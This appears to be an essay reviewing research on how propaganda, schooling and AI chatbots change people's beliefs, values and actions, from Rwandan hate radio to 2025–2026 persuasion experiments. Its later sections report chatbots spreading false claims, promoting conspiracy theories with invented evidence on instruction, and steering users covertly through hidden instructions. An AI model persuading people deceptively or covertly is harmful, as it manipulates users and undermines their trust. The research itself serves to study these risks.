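The drama hardly changed what listeners believed. They were no more likely than the others to think that violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share the blame for it, and slightly less likely to think that traumatised people can recover. Many listeners had lived through the events the characters were explaining. One said the violence had fallen on them "like a sudden rain", which is hard to reconcile with a lesson about gradual escalation. RTLM's claims about secret Tutsi plans were much harder for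 listeners to check against their own experience.

*New Dawn* did change what Paluck calls *perceived norms*, meaning what people think others do or ought to do. Someone who would have had a 50 percent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group without the program would have had about a 40 percent chance after listening for a year. Listeners also became more willing to say that people should speak up when they disagree. At the end of the study, each community received a stereo and had to decide who would look after it. Usually someone proposed giving it to the local authority. At least one person then objected in five of the six communities that had heard *New Dawn*, but in only one of the six that had heard the health drama.

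The behavioural result is striking, though it rests on six pairs of communities and a handful of remarks. The label "norms" also covers different things. A person who says that people should speak up may be reporting their own moral judgement, and advice to one's children may express an attitude to other groups. The question most plainly about what other people were like was whether there was mistrust in the community, and the answers didn't change.

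Even so, perceived norms are a plausible third route from a message to an act. A perceived norm is strictly a belief, because someone can be wrong about what others do or accept. But it can change behaviour without changing what a person thinks of the victims or how much they care about them. In the neighbour example, someone might call the police because everyone else in the street is doing it, even though *p*, *H* and *C* have not changed.

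This may have happened in Rwanda in 1994. Paluck cites studies that found many killers had no strong personal hatred of Tutsis, but that officials, neighbours and the media had made killing seem appropriate and necessary. Li (2004) describes the genocide as "diffuse, routinized, and intimate", and thinks RTLM helped make it part of everyday life.

Fear and coordination could have had the same result. RTLM's message was in effect "kill or be killed", and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A man who joined in because he expected to die otherwise was acting on a true belief, so correcting the lies about Tutsis would not have removed his reason to take part. The station also broadcast people's names and whereabouts, which helped killers who needed no persuading. Yanagizawa-Drott found that militia violence rose sharply only once a large part of a village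 could hear RTLM. Each listener may have been more willing to act when he knew that the others had heard the same thing, although the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

### Growing up under a regime

A child who grows up under a dictatorship hears its messages for years, from people the child trusts, and may know of no alternative. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied the effect of this on Germans, using national surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked people of all ages about Jews. People who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to be committed antisemites, defined as those who gave extreme answers to a whole series of questions.

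Old age can't explain this, because people who were already adults when Hitler took power were less antisemitic than those who had been children. As with radio, the regime had most success where it could build on existing prejudice, and the increase was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

The outcome measured was an attitude. One question asked whether Jews have too much influence in the world, which is close to a factual belief. Another asked how people would feel about a Jew marrying into their family, which depends more on emotion. We therefore can't tell whether the children of the 1930s kept false beliefs, a dislike of Jews or both. Whichever it was, many of them kept it through the defeat of the regime, the Nuremberg trials and half a century of public information about the Holocaust. No other historical case comes as close to testing whether correction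 works on a whole generation.

Germany provided another comparison, because East and West Germans had lived in one country until 1945 and then spent more than forty years under different economic systems. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked who should provide for people such as the sick, the old and the unemployed. East Germans were more likely to say that the state should, even after adjustment for income and other circumstances that give people a stake in the answer. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

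Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln call these answers preferences, but support for state provision is also an attitude, which may come from valuing equality or from a belief about what causes poverty. East Germans were more likely to say that social conditions, rather than a person's own efforts, decide how well someone does in life. Some may also have been used to the state providing for people.

The gap was already narrowing, because older people were dying and some of the others were changing their minds. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that, at the pace they observed, East and West would agree in one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years. That estimate extends the change between two surveys only five years apart, so the number of years is much less certain than the direction of the trend.

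School was only one of many influences in both German studies, but a Chinese reform makes it possible to study textbooks more or less alone. Provinces introduced a new high-school curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010, and the government had openly stated which political views the new textbooks should encourage. Davide Cantoni and four colleagues surveyed about 2,000 Peking University students for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). They compared students from the same province who had started high school just before and just after the change, and used other provinces to account for differences between year groups.

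Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. They also viewed democracy differently and were more likely to regard China as already democratic. These are partly beliefs and partly attitudes. The evidence that the books changed behaviour was mixed. The students were an elite who had done very well in exams on this material, so some may just have remembered the approved answers. Still, the effect of three years of ordinary lessons lasted at least into university.

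### Values that people will not trade

Offering people money to give up a sacred value can harden their opposition to a deal. *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Ginges, Atran, Medin and Shikaki, 2007) reports experiments that presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required the participant's own side to give up something many of them held sacred. For settlers this was land in the West Bank, and for refugees it was the right to return to their families' former homes in Israel.

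Some participants saw only this basic deal, while others saw a version that added a material benefit, such as large yearly payments from abroad. Among people who held the issue sacred, the added benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition. If they had been weighing gains against losses, it should have made the deal more acceptable, or at worst made no difference. In a third version, the other side also gave up something sacred to it. This brought participants no material gain, but it reduced support for violence.

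Atran uses the term *devoted actor* for someone who holds a sacred value and feels completely at one with a group that shares it. He argues that such people will fight and make sacrifices with little regard for their chances of success. Atran and his colleagues interviewed fighters on both sides of the war against Islamic State in Iraq and found this combination among those most willing to die. If Atran is right, a devoted actor will keep fighting even when convinced that his side will lose, whereas an ordinary soldier might go home.

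The experiments tested offers, not evidence, so they do not show that facts can't change sacred values. A settler may refuse to give up land because he believes God promised it to his people, and he might think differently if he lost his faith. The experiments also measured what people said about imaginary deals.

Sacred values can also be recent. In 2010 Morteza Dehghani, Atran and others reported that a minority of Iranians had come to treat the country's nuclear energy programme as sacred, and that offers of economic rewards for giving it up made them angrier. A government can apparently make a fairly new policy sacred to some people, probably by linking it to things they already value, such as national independence.

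### Speed and persistence

The six studies of propaganda and schooling differ in what they measured and in how long they waited.

| Study | Exposure | Kind of outcome | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanagizawa-Drott | Months of hate radio | Acts, whatever the motive | During the broadcasts |
| Adena and colleagues | Five weeks of Nazi radio before the 1933 vote, then years of it | Acts and attitudes | At the vote, then up to 1942 |
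| Paluck | A year of monthly drama sessions | Perceived norms and acts, with little change in beliefs | At the end of the year |
| Voigtländer and Voth | A childhood under the Nazis | Attitude | 50 to 60 years after the regime fell |
| Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln | Up to four decades of communism | Attitude, perhaps resting partly on values | 7 and 12 years after reunification |
| Cantoni and colleagues | Three years of new textbooks | Beliefs and attitudes | At university |

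Messages can evidently move people to act within weeks, and the effects of an upbringing can last most of a lifetime. The speed of the radio campaigns suggests that a propagandist who wants quick results will do better to work with the values people already have, by telling them whom to fear or blame. Nobody has shown a broadcast giving a population new values in five weeks. This evidence doesn't establish a general rule that beliefs change quickly and briefly while values change slowly and permanently.

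The evidence on persistence is harder to interpret. The radio studies didn't follow listeners after the broadcasts ended, so they can't show that the effects were short-lived. The studies of upbringing found lasting effects on attitudes, but none measured value priorities, and a false belief learned at eight may last as long as a value learned at the same age. The children also had far more exposure than the radio listeners, at an age when they had little to compare it with.

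Germany after 1945 suggests that perceived norms can change much faster than attitudes learned in childhood. Within a few years, people who had heard antisemitism from their teachers were living in a country where no respectable politician would repeat it. Many of them followed the new norms in public but still gave antisemitic answers in interviews fifty years later.

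## How easily AI changes what people believe

Radio sent every listener the same message, but a chatbot can answer each person's objections and supply new facts within seconds. Its influence is also easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign who talks to it and which side it argues. Several very large experiments of this kind appeared in 2025 and 2026. Most measured agreement with a political statement, which is an attitude, but they also provide good evidence about which kinds of argument change people's answers.

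### Facts in large quantities

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the largest of these experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They had 76,977 adults in the UK each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a stance the researchers had chosen. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

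The researchers also randomly varied how they told the model to persuade. When given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the model moved people 8.3 points further than the control group. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved them 10.6 points, more than with any other instruction. Telling it to use deep canvassing or moral reframing worked less well than the basic instruction. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the other person's experiences and listens without judging. Moral reframing presents a policy as serving values the listener already holds, for instance by describing forest protection to a patriot as care for the homeland.

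Moral reframing appeals to people's existing values and doesn't try to change them, so its poor result is not evidence that values are hard to change. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that people might respond better to these techniques from a human than from a machine.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. Giving the model people's earlier answers, or training it on data about their age, sex and politics, mattered much less, adding less than half a point on average.

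Persuasion of this kind doesn't require the largest models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that reply. With this method, a small model that anyone can download was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from the previous summer.

Accuracy suffered, however. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, mostly with another AI system, 81 percent were accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, and look more like a by-product of making so many claims. When one model was told to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

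Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. This combination made 22.5 claims per conversation. Of these, 30 percent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition. A campaign could therefore leave its listeners with several false beliefs while trying only to win an argument.

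### Champion debaters against a fast typist

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK exchanged text messages about one of ten policies with either a person or an AI system, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

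| Human persuaders | Effect, in points above the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. (The lead in the last row comes from their own experiment, so it doesn't add up to quite the same total as the others.)

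Holding the AI to roughly human length and speed worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the restriction, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. That lead seems to have come mainly from saying more. The experiments used only text, and the lead might be smaller in spoken conversation because people speak much faster than they type.

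Whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

These figures describe people's opinions within minutes of the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

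### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Confidence that aircraft are secretly spraying chemicals on the public is much closer to a pure belief than support for a policy, which mixes beliefs with values. An earlier experiment by Thomas Costello and two colleagues had shown that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories like this one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also tested AI that argued for them. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory.

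The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. People's confidence in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference that could easily be chance. The ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracies just as readily and had similar effects, raising confidence by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. On average, then, the truth had no consistent advantage. But large shifts toward the truth were more common in the first experiment, where 16 percent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

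In a third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The model still lowered people's confidence in a theory by 11 points when it argued against it, but raised their confidence by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really try, and often argued against the theory once it began setting out the facts. The 4.6-point rise shows that a model can mislead people with true statements. For example, it can point out that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, and let the reader conclude that aircraft trails are another such experiment.

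Developers can build similar restraint into a model. The fourth experiment gave four of the most advanced models of the time permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised confidence in it by 23 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 21 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so confidence fell by 14 points.

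The new beliefs could also be corrected. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government was spraying chemicals to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o argued for the claim with invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after a second conversation in which the AI rebutted its own false claims. On average, corrections in the first experiment lowered confidence by 19 points and left people about 6 points more sceptical than at the start.

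Under the correction test, we would expect this result if the AI had changed only beliefs. It is also close to a best case, because people were told immediately and plainly that the AI had misled them, and the correction addressed each false claim. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments paid people to discuss a subject on which the AI could try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people talk to an AI about whatever they like. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups.

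For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these two groups also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

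Eight weeks of covert argument under a hidden instruction moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. The covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the home page for all three groups, but 40 percent of treated users still never saw the topic mentioned.

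The rarity of the covert arguments can't be the whole explanation for their small effect, though. Among users who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. The covert passages were also short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a sentence or two in the middle of budgeting advice won't change people's views much.

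An earlier test on the same platform supports this. Researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot, and secretly told the chatbot to present social media favourably to half of them. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, so a hidden slant can work when it concerns the topic of the conversation.

The tenfold gap also depends partly on timing. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards and cancelled a planned later survey, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the end of the study. If the effect of 0.36 faded as steeply as the AI's effect did in the debating experiments, it would be about 0.05 some months later, although the covert effect would presumably fade too.

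The survey again measured an attitude, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot changed people's values or their beliefs about what a basic income would do. The experiment therefore tests covert AI persuasion in general, not only persuasion through beliefs. A persuader trying to change a broad value might find more chances to do so, since almost any conversation about other people would provide one.

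The hidden instruction was deliberately mild, and a company could use a stronger one. But it would risk losing customers, because users whose chatbot had even the mild instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

### When a new belief leaves the choice alone

Even a successful change of belief may make no difference to what someone does. During the 2016 American election, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested corrections of two misleading claims by Donald Trump (*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*). In the first experiment, people read a news article about his convention speech, which had described crime as rising across the country. Some versions of the article added FBI figures showing that violent crime had fallen over the long term.

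Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 without a correction and 3.31 with one, on a five-point scale where higher numbers mean more crime than before. When the article also quoted his campaign chairman rejecting the figures, they averaged 3.62, so the correction still had an effect. But their opinion of Trump did not measurably change.

The second experiment took place on the night of a presidential debate, after Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A correction made his supporters' beliefs about unemployment there more accurate. Five days later, these supporters were somewhat less likely to think he had won the debate, but just as likely to plan to vote for him.

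The simplest explanation is that a voter has many reasons for supporting a candidate, and one statistic is only a small part of the case. The neighbour example works the same way. If *p* × *H* is 50 and *C* is 10, a correction that halves *p* lowers the product to 25, which is still more than *C*, so the person still makes the report.

A longer conversation may do more. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. These conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, again mainly through relevant facts. So Nyhan and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that votes follow beliefs, but it doesn't prove that facts can't change votes.

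The conspiracy experiments showed a similar gap between private belief and public action. Costello and colleagues asked people to draft a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Claude, Grok and Gemini all made people believe the theories more, but none clearly increased the proportion who would post in support of them. When the AI argued against the theories, that proportion fell by 24 percentage points across the four models. People may be wary of publicly repeating a claim that could embarrass them, even if they half believe it.

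### Donations and petitions

AI had a much larger effect on behaviour in the last of the debating experiments, which was about charity. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

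The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. This looks like the simplest kind of influence through beliefs, since most people already care about children and only need to learn that their money would help. Unlike the fact-checks, this information bore directly on the choice. The decision also involved less than a pound, and few people have loyalties that would stop them from giving to Save the Children.

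Changed beliefs may not explain all of the AI's effect, since participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on stirring their emotions, helping them plan and leading them towards a commitment. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 to divide, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison between changing people's minds and getting them to act. AI models tried to get 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments, signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that most increased support for a petition weren't the ones that most increased signing.

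Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign the petition. Facts raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points when the model could combine them with techniques such as making a plan or asking for a series of small commitments. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it.

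Facts can still change behaviour, since their effect was about two-thirds as large as the largest one. The eight approaches also produced such similar signature results that any link with attitudes would be hard to see. The split between supporters and others is more informative. Someone who already agrees with a petition and signs it because a chatbot asks may not have changed their beliefs or their values. Part of AI's influence on behaviour, like the influence of perceived norms in Rwanda, may therefore not fit the simple division between beliefs and values.

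### How often people meet such arguments

Most of what we know comes from studies that paid participants for their attention. Simon argues that making a persuasive argument is easy, but getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Zhongren Chen and colleagues calculated that persuading one voter with AI would cost $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This fits Simon's point about attention, because AI makes the argument itself almost free but a campaign still has to find people willing to have the conversation.

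Political conversations are a small share of ordinary AI use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent, or 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. A wider category that includes public policy and social issues made up nearly 6 percent.

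Persuading a small share of people can still matter, because hundreds of millions use chatbots each week and a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election. Campaigns also reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters, which lets them start the conversation themselves. The covert experiment didn't test how well that works, because its chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up the subject. It also provides little evidence about people who ask a chatbot how to vote. They have already raised the subject and want an answer, so they are closer to the participants in the open conversation, although Velez and colleagues expect people interested enough to ask to also be harder to persuade.

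## How easily AI changes what people value

Many people now ask chatbots for advice about a job, a quarrel or a family duty. Such questions usually involve competing values, so discussing them with a chatbot could change how much weight a person gives to each value. To test this, researchers have to distinguish a change in values from a change in opinion about a single subject. They mostly use questionnaires and moral dilemmas.

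### Measuring values and moral leanings

Schwartz's current questionnaire contains 57 one-sentence portraits, each of a person who holds a particular value, along the lines of "It is important to her to have a good time". People rate how much each portrait resembles them from 1 to 6. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the method assumes people can recognise their own values in a description of someone else, even if they have never thought about those values in the abstract.

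Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, but pursuing a value tends to hinder those on the opposite side. Researchers often divide the circle into four groups.

| Group | Values it contains | Focus | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Personal | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | Personal | Conservation |
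| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Social | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Social | Self-enhancement |

Some people rate almost everything highly, so researchers measure priorities by subtracting a person's average rating from each of their scores. Someone who gives every portrait a 5 then gets the same adjusted scores as someone who gives every portrait a 3. But if a person starts to rate power higher and rates kindness as before, their adjusted score for kindness falls, even though they care about kindness as much as they did before.

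Moral dilemmas are a less direct method. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes one in which a mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old woman. Someone who refuses to swerve may be following a rule against harming people, and someone who swerves may be trying to save as many as possible. But we can't tell from a single answer how strong each leaning is. A person might swerve because they care a lot about saving lives, or because they have few qualms about hitting the old woman.

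*Process dissociation* separates the two leanings by adding a second version of each dilemma. In this one, swerving would hit a group of children, so the rule and the outcome both count against it. Let *r*<sub>conflict</sub> be the share of dilemmas of the first kind in which a person rejects the harmful act, and *r*<sub>agree</sub> the share for the second kind. The outcome-based leaning *U* and the rule-based leaning *D* are then

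*U* = *r*<sub>agree</sub> − *r*<sub>conflict</sub> and *D* = *r*<sub>conflict</sub> / (1 − *U*).

Suppose someone rejects the harm in nine out of ten dilemmas where rule and outcome agree, and in six out of ten where they conflict. *U* is 0.3 and *D* is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If they later reject the harm in only three of the ten conflict dilemmas, *U* doubles to 0.6 while *D* slips to 0.75. The method therefore puts most of the change down to a greater concern for outcomes. (For someone who always chooses the better outcome, *U* is 1 and *D* would require dividing by zero, so researchers leave such people out.)

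Philosophers call the two leanings deontological and utilitarian, but Ludwig and colleagues point out that a person can have either without being committed to a moral philosophy. The scores also change with passing states of mind. When Conway and Gawronski (2013) introduced the method to moral psychology in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, they found that keeping people mentally busy lowered the outcome-based score and arousing empathy raised the rule-based one. A change in either score is therefore a change in moral judgements, but not necessarily the result of a change in values.

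### Changing values before AI

Adults' values usually change slowly, but a short exercise can change how people rate their values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments published between 1998 and 2019. Most reported a significant change, and the effects were usually small to medium.

The methods varied widely. In one experiment, British students saw a made-up ranking in which their peers put one group of values first. They read an essay about the importance of those values and wrote about why their peers might hold them. The students then rated those values higher and the opposite ones lower. Other researchers had people think about their own death, or showed German teenagers scenes from the film *Into the Wild*. The largest effects came from shutting four people in a simulated space habitat for 180 days.

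*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) describes a more practical example. Its 30-minute exercise aimed to increase benevolence, the value of caring for people one is close to. Students read scientific evidence about the benefits of helping, ticked off helpful things they had done, described an occasion when they had helped someone, and then wrote an essay to persuade others that helping matters. A control group did similar exercises about whether personality can change.

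The experiments involved 142 students in the United States and Israel. Russo and colleagues report that the exercise raised the importance students gave to the target values by 0.53 standard deviations and made them more willing to help. An effect remained four weeks later. The exercise consisted entirely of reading, remembering and writing, so a chatbot could easily lead someone through it.

Blankenship's experiment on affirmative action suggested that people are poorly prepared for attacks on their values. Practice seems to help. In one of the reviewed experiments, students read an attack on equality. Those who had first written down reasons for or against equality then rated it 0.57 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't.

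This literature has several weaknesses. Most participants were students, few researchers checked whether the changes lasted, and experiments that failed may never have been published. Most of the experiments tried to make people care more about others, so students who had just read about the benefits of kindness could guess which answer the researcher hoped for. There is less evidence on whether people can be made to care less about others, the change that matters most for harm.

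### Chatbots with a moral philosophy

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o, by then an old model. One reasoned from moral rules and the other from outcomes. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again, typically exchanging two or three messages. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without help.

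The table gives average scores on scales where the overall average is about 0 and the standard deviation about 1.

| Chatbot | Leaning measured | Before | After talking | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

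Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it had been programmed with and had no clear effect on the other leaning. The study had no group that talked to neither chatbot, so we can't tell how people's answers would have changed just from seeing the same dilemmas again. But repetition can't explain why the two groups moved apart, because both repeated the dilemmas equally.

The second study, with 274 Americans, included a group that didn't talk to a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules and 0.75 lower on outcomes. Those who talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.67 higher on outcomes and about the same on rules. This study didn't measure people's leanings beforehand, but random assignment makes large initial differences between the groups unlikely. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the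 chatbots changed people's verdicts.

In both studies, people judged the same dilemmas they had just discussed, so someone who remembered the chatbot's case for sparing the old woman could repeat it. To see whether the effect went further, Lyu and colleagues also asked people in the second study about 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, none of which the chatbots had argued for or against.

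By making people lean more towards rule-based morality, the rule-based chatbot appeared to lower agreement with free access to abortion by an estimated 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, with compulsory vaccination by 0.44 and with the torture of terrorists by 0.31. It also appeared to lower people's willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. These include both gun restrictions and the death penalty, so the chatbot can't just have moved people to the left or right. Lyu and colleagues think that people who worry about breaking moral rules see any new policy as a risk, and feel less responsible for harm that comes from leaving things as they are.

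These figures are *indirect effects*, which combine two findings: the chatbot raised people's rule-based scores, and people with higher scores liked the policies less. Random assignment supports only the first finding. Religious people, for example, might both refuse to harm anyone in a dilemma and oppose abortion, without either causing the other. An indirect effect can also differ from the overall gap in support between people who talked to the chatbot and people who didn't.

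The outcome-based chatbot had no clear indirect effect on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because people who agree that outcomes matter most can still disagree about what a policy will do. If they are right, this limits what a persuader can achieve by changing values alone. For example, making someone care more about outcomes won't make them support a vaccine mandate if they believe vaccines are dangerous.

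### A chatbot that always pushed towards the middle

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could make the same person's moral judgments either harsher or more lenient. In Hong Kong, 53 people read descriptions of eight everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work or a teacher hitting a sleepy pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9, then rated it again after five minutes with a chatbot.

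For four of the eight wrongs, the chatbot discussed the case with instructions to change the person's rating. If the person had given more than 5, it tried to make them more lenient, and if they had given less than 5, it tried to make them stricter. It was told to use questions and comparisons and not to reveal its aim. For the other four wrongs, a chatbot made small talk about things such as cats and dogs.

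Among the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions and who completed the follow-up, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 when it argued for strictness and fell from 7.49 to 7.10 when it argued for leniency. After small talk, the average stayed at 5.40. The paper reports very large effect sizes, up to 1.576 within the session, but these figures appear to be the standard deviations of the changes. Dividing the average changes by them gives effect sizes of about 0.79 for strictness and 0.54 for leniency. By the same calculation, the effects two weeks later are slightly smaller, at 0.65 and 0.51, although the paper reports that they grew.

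A more serious worry is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where ratings tend to drift anyway. Someone who gives the manager a 9 may have been in a bad mood or answered in a hurry, and will probably give a lower number next time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The small-talk cases, taken together, don't rule it out, because their ratings started near the middle and wouldn't be expected to drift in either direction.

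Teng and colleagues therefore split the small-talk cases by whether people had first rated them above or below 5, and compared each set with the discussed cases that had started on the same side. Within the session, ratings changed detectably in both discussed sets but in neither small-talk set. This makes regression to the mean an unlikely explanation for the immediate effect, although the evidence is weaker for leniency, where chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 22.

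The check is less reassuring about the follow-up. Over the two weeks, ratings also fell for the small-talk cases that had started above 5, as regression to the mean would predict. Teng and colleagues compared the two sets of cases only from the end of the session onwards, not from the first rating, so we can't tell how much of the later leniency was due to the chatbot.

The experiment also measures the effects of discussion and persuasion together, and no statistical check can separate them, because the comparison conversation was about cats. Five minutes of talking about the manager with someone who took no side might also have softened an extreme verdict, simply by bringing up the case for the other view.

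### Did the verdicts change because values did?

People may change a verdict because they have learned or imagined something new about the case. The instructions to Teng's chatbot encouraged this kind of change. To make people more lenient, it was told to bring up the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under, what they might not have known and whether the damage could be undone. To make people stricter, it was told to mention foreseeable harm, the duties of the wrongdoer's job and the alternatives they had ignored.

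Most of these are facts or guesses about what happened. A participant who had pictured a corrupt manager might now picture one who was under pressure and had nobody else to promote. The participant would then give a lower rating without caring any less about fairness, and would judge a manager they knew to be corrupt as severely as before.

Two of the results fit this explanation. First, many participants became stricter about some wrongs and more lenient about others within an hour, which is hard to explain as a general change in how much they cared about morality. (The cases involved different values, so a combination of smaller changes in values is possible.) Second, the chatbot had only weak and inconsistent effects on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved. Teng and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which aimed only at the ratings of immorality.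 But someone who had come to care more about fairness would probably want unfairness punished more, whatever the instructions were.

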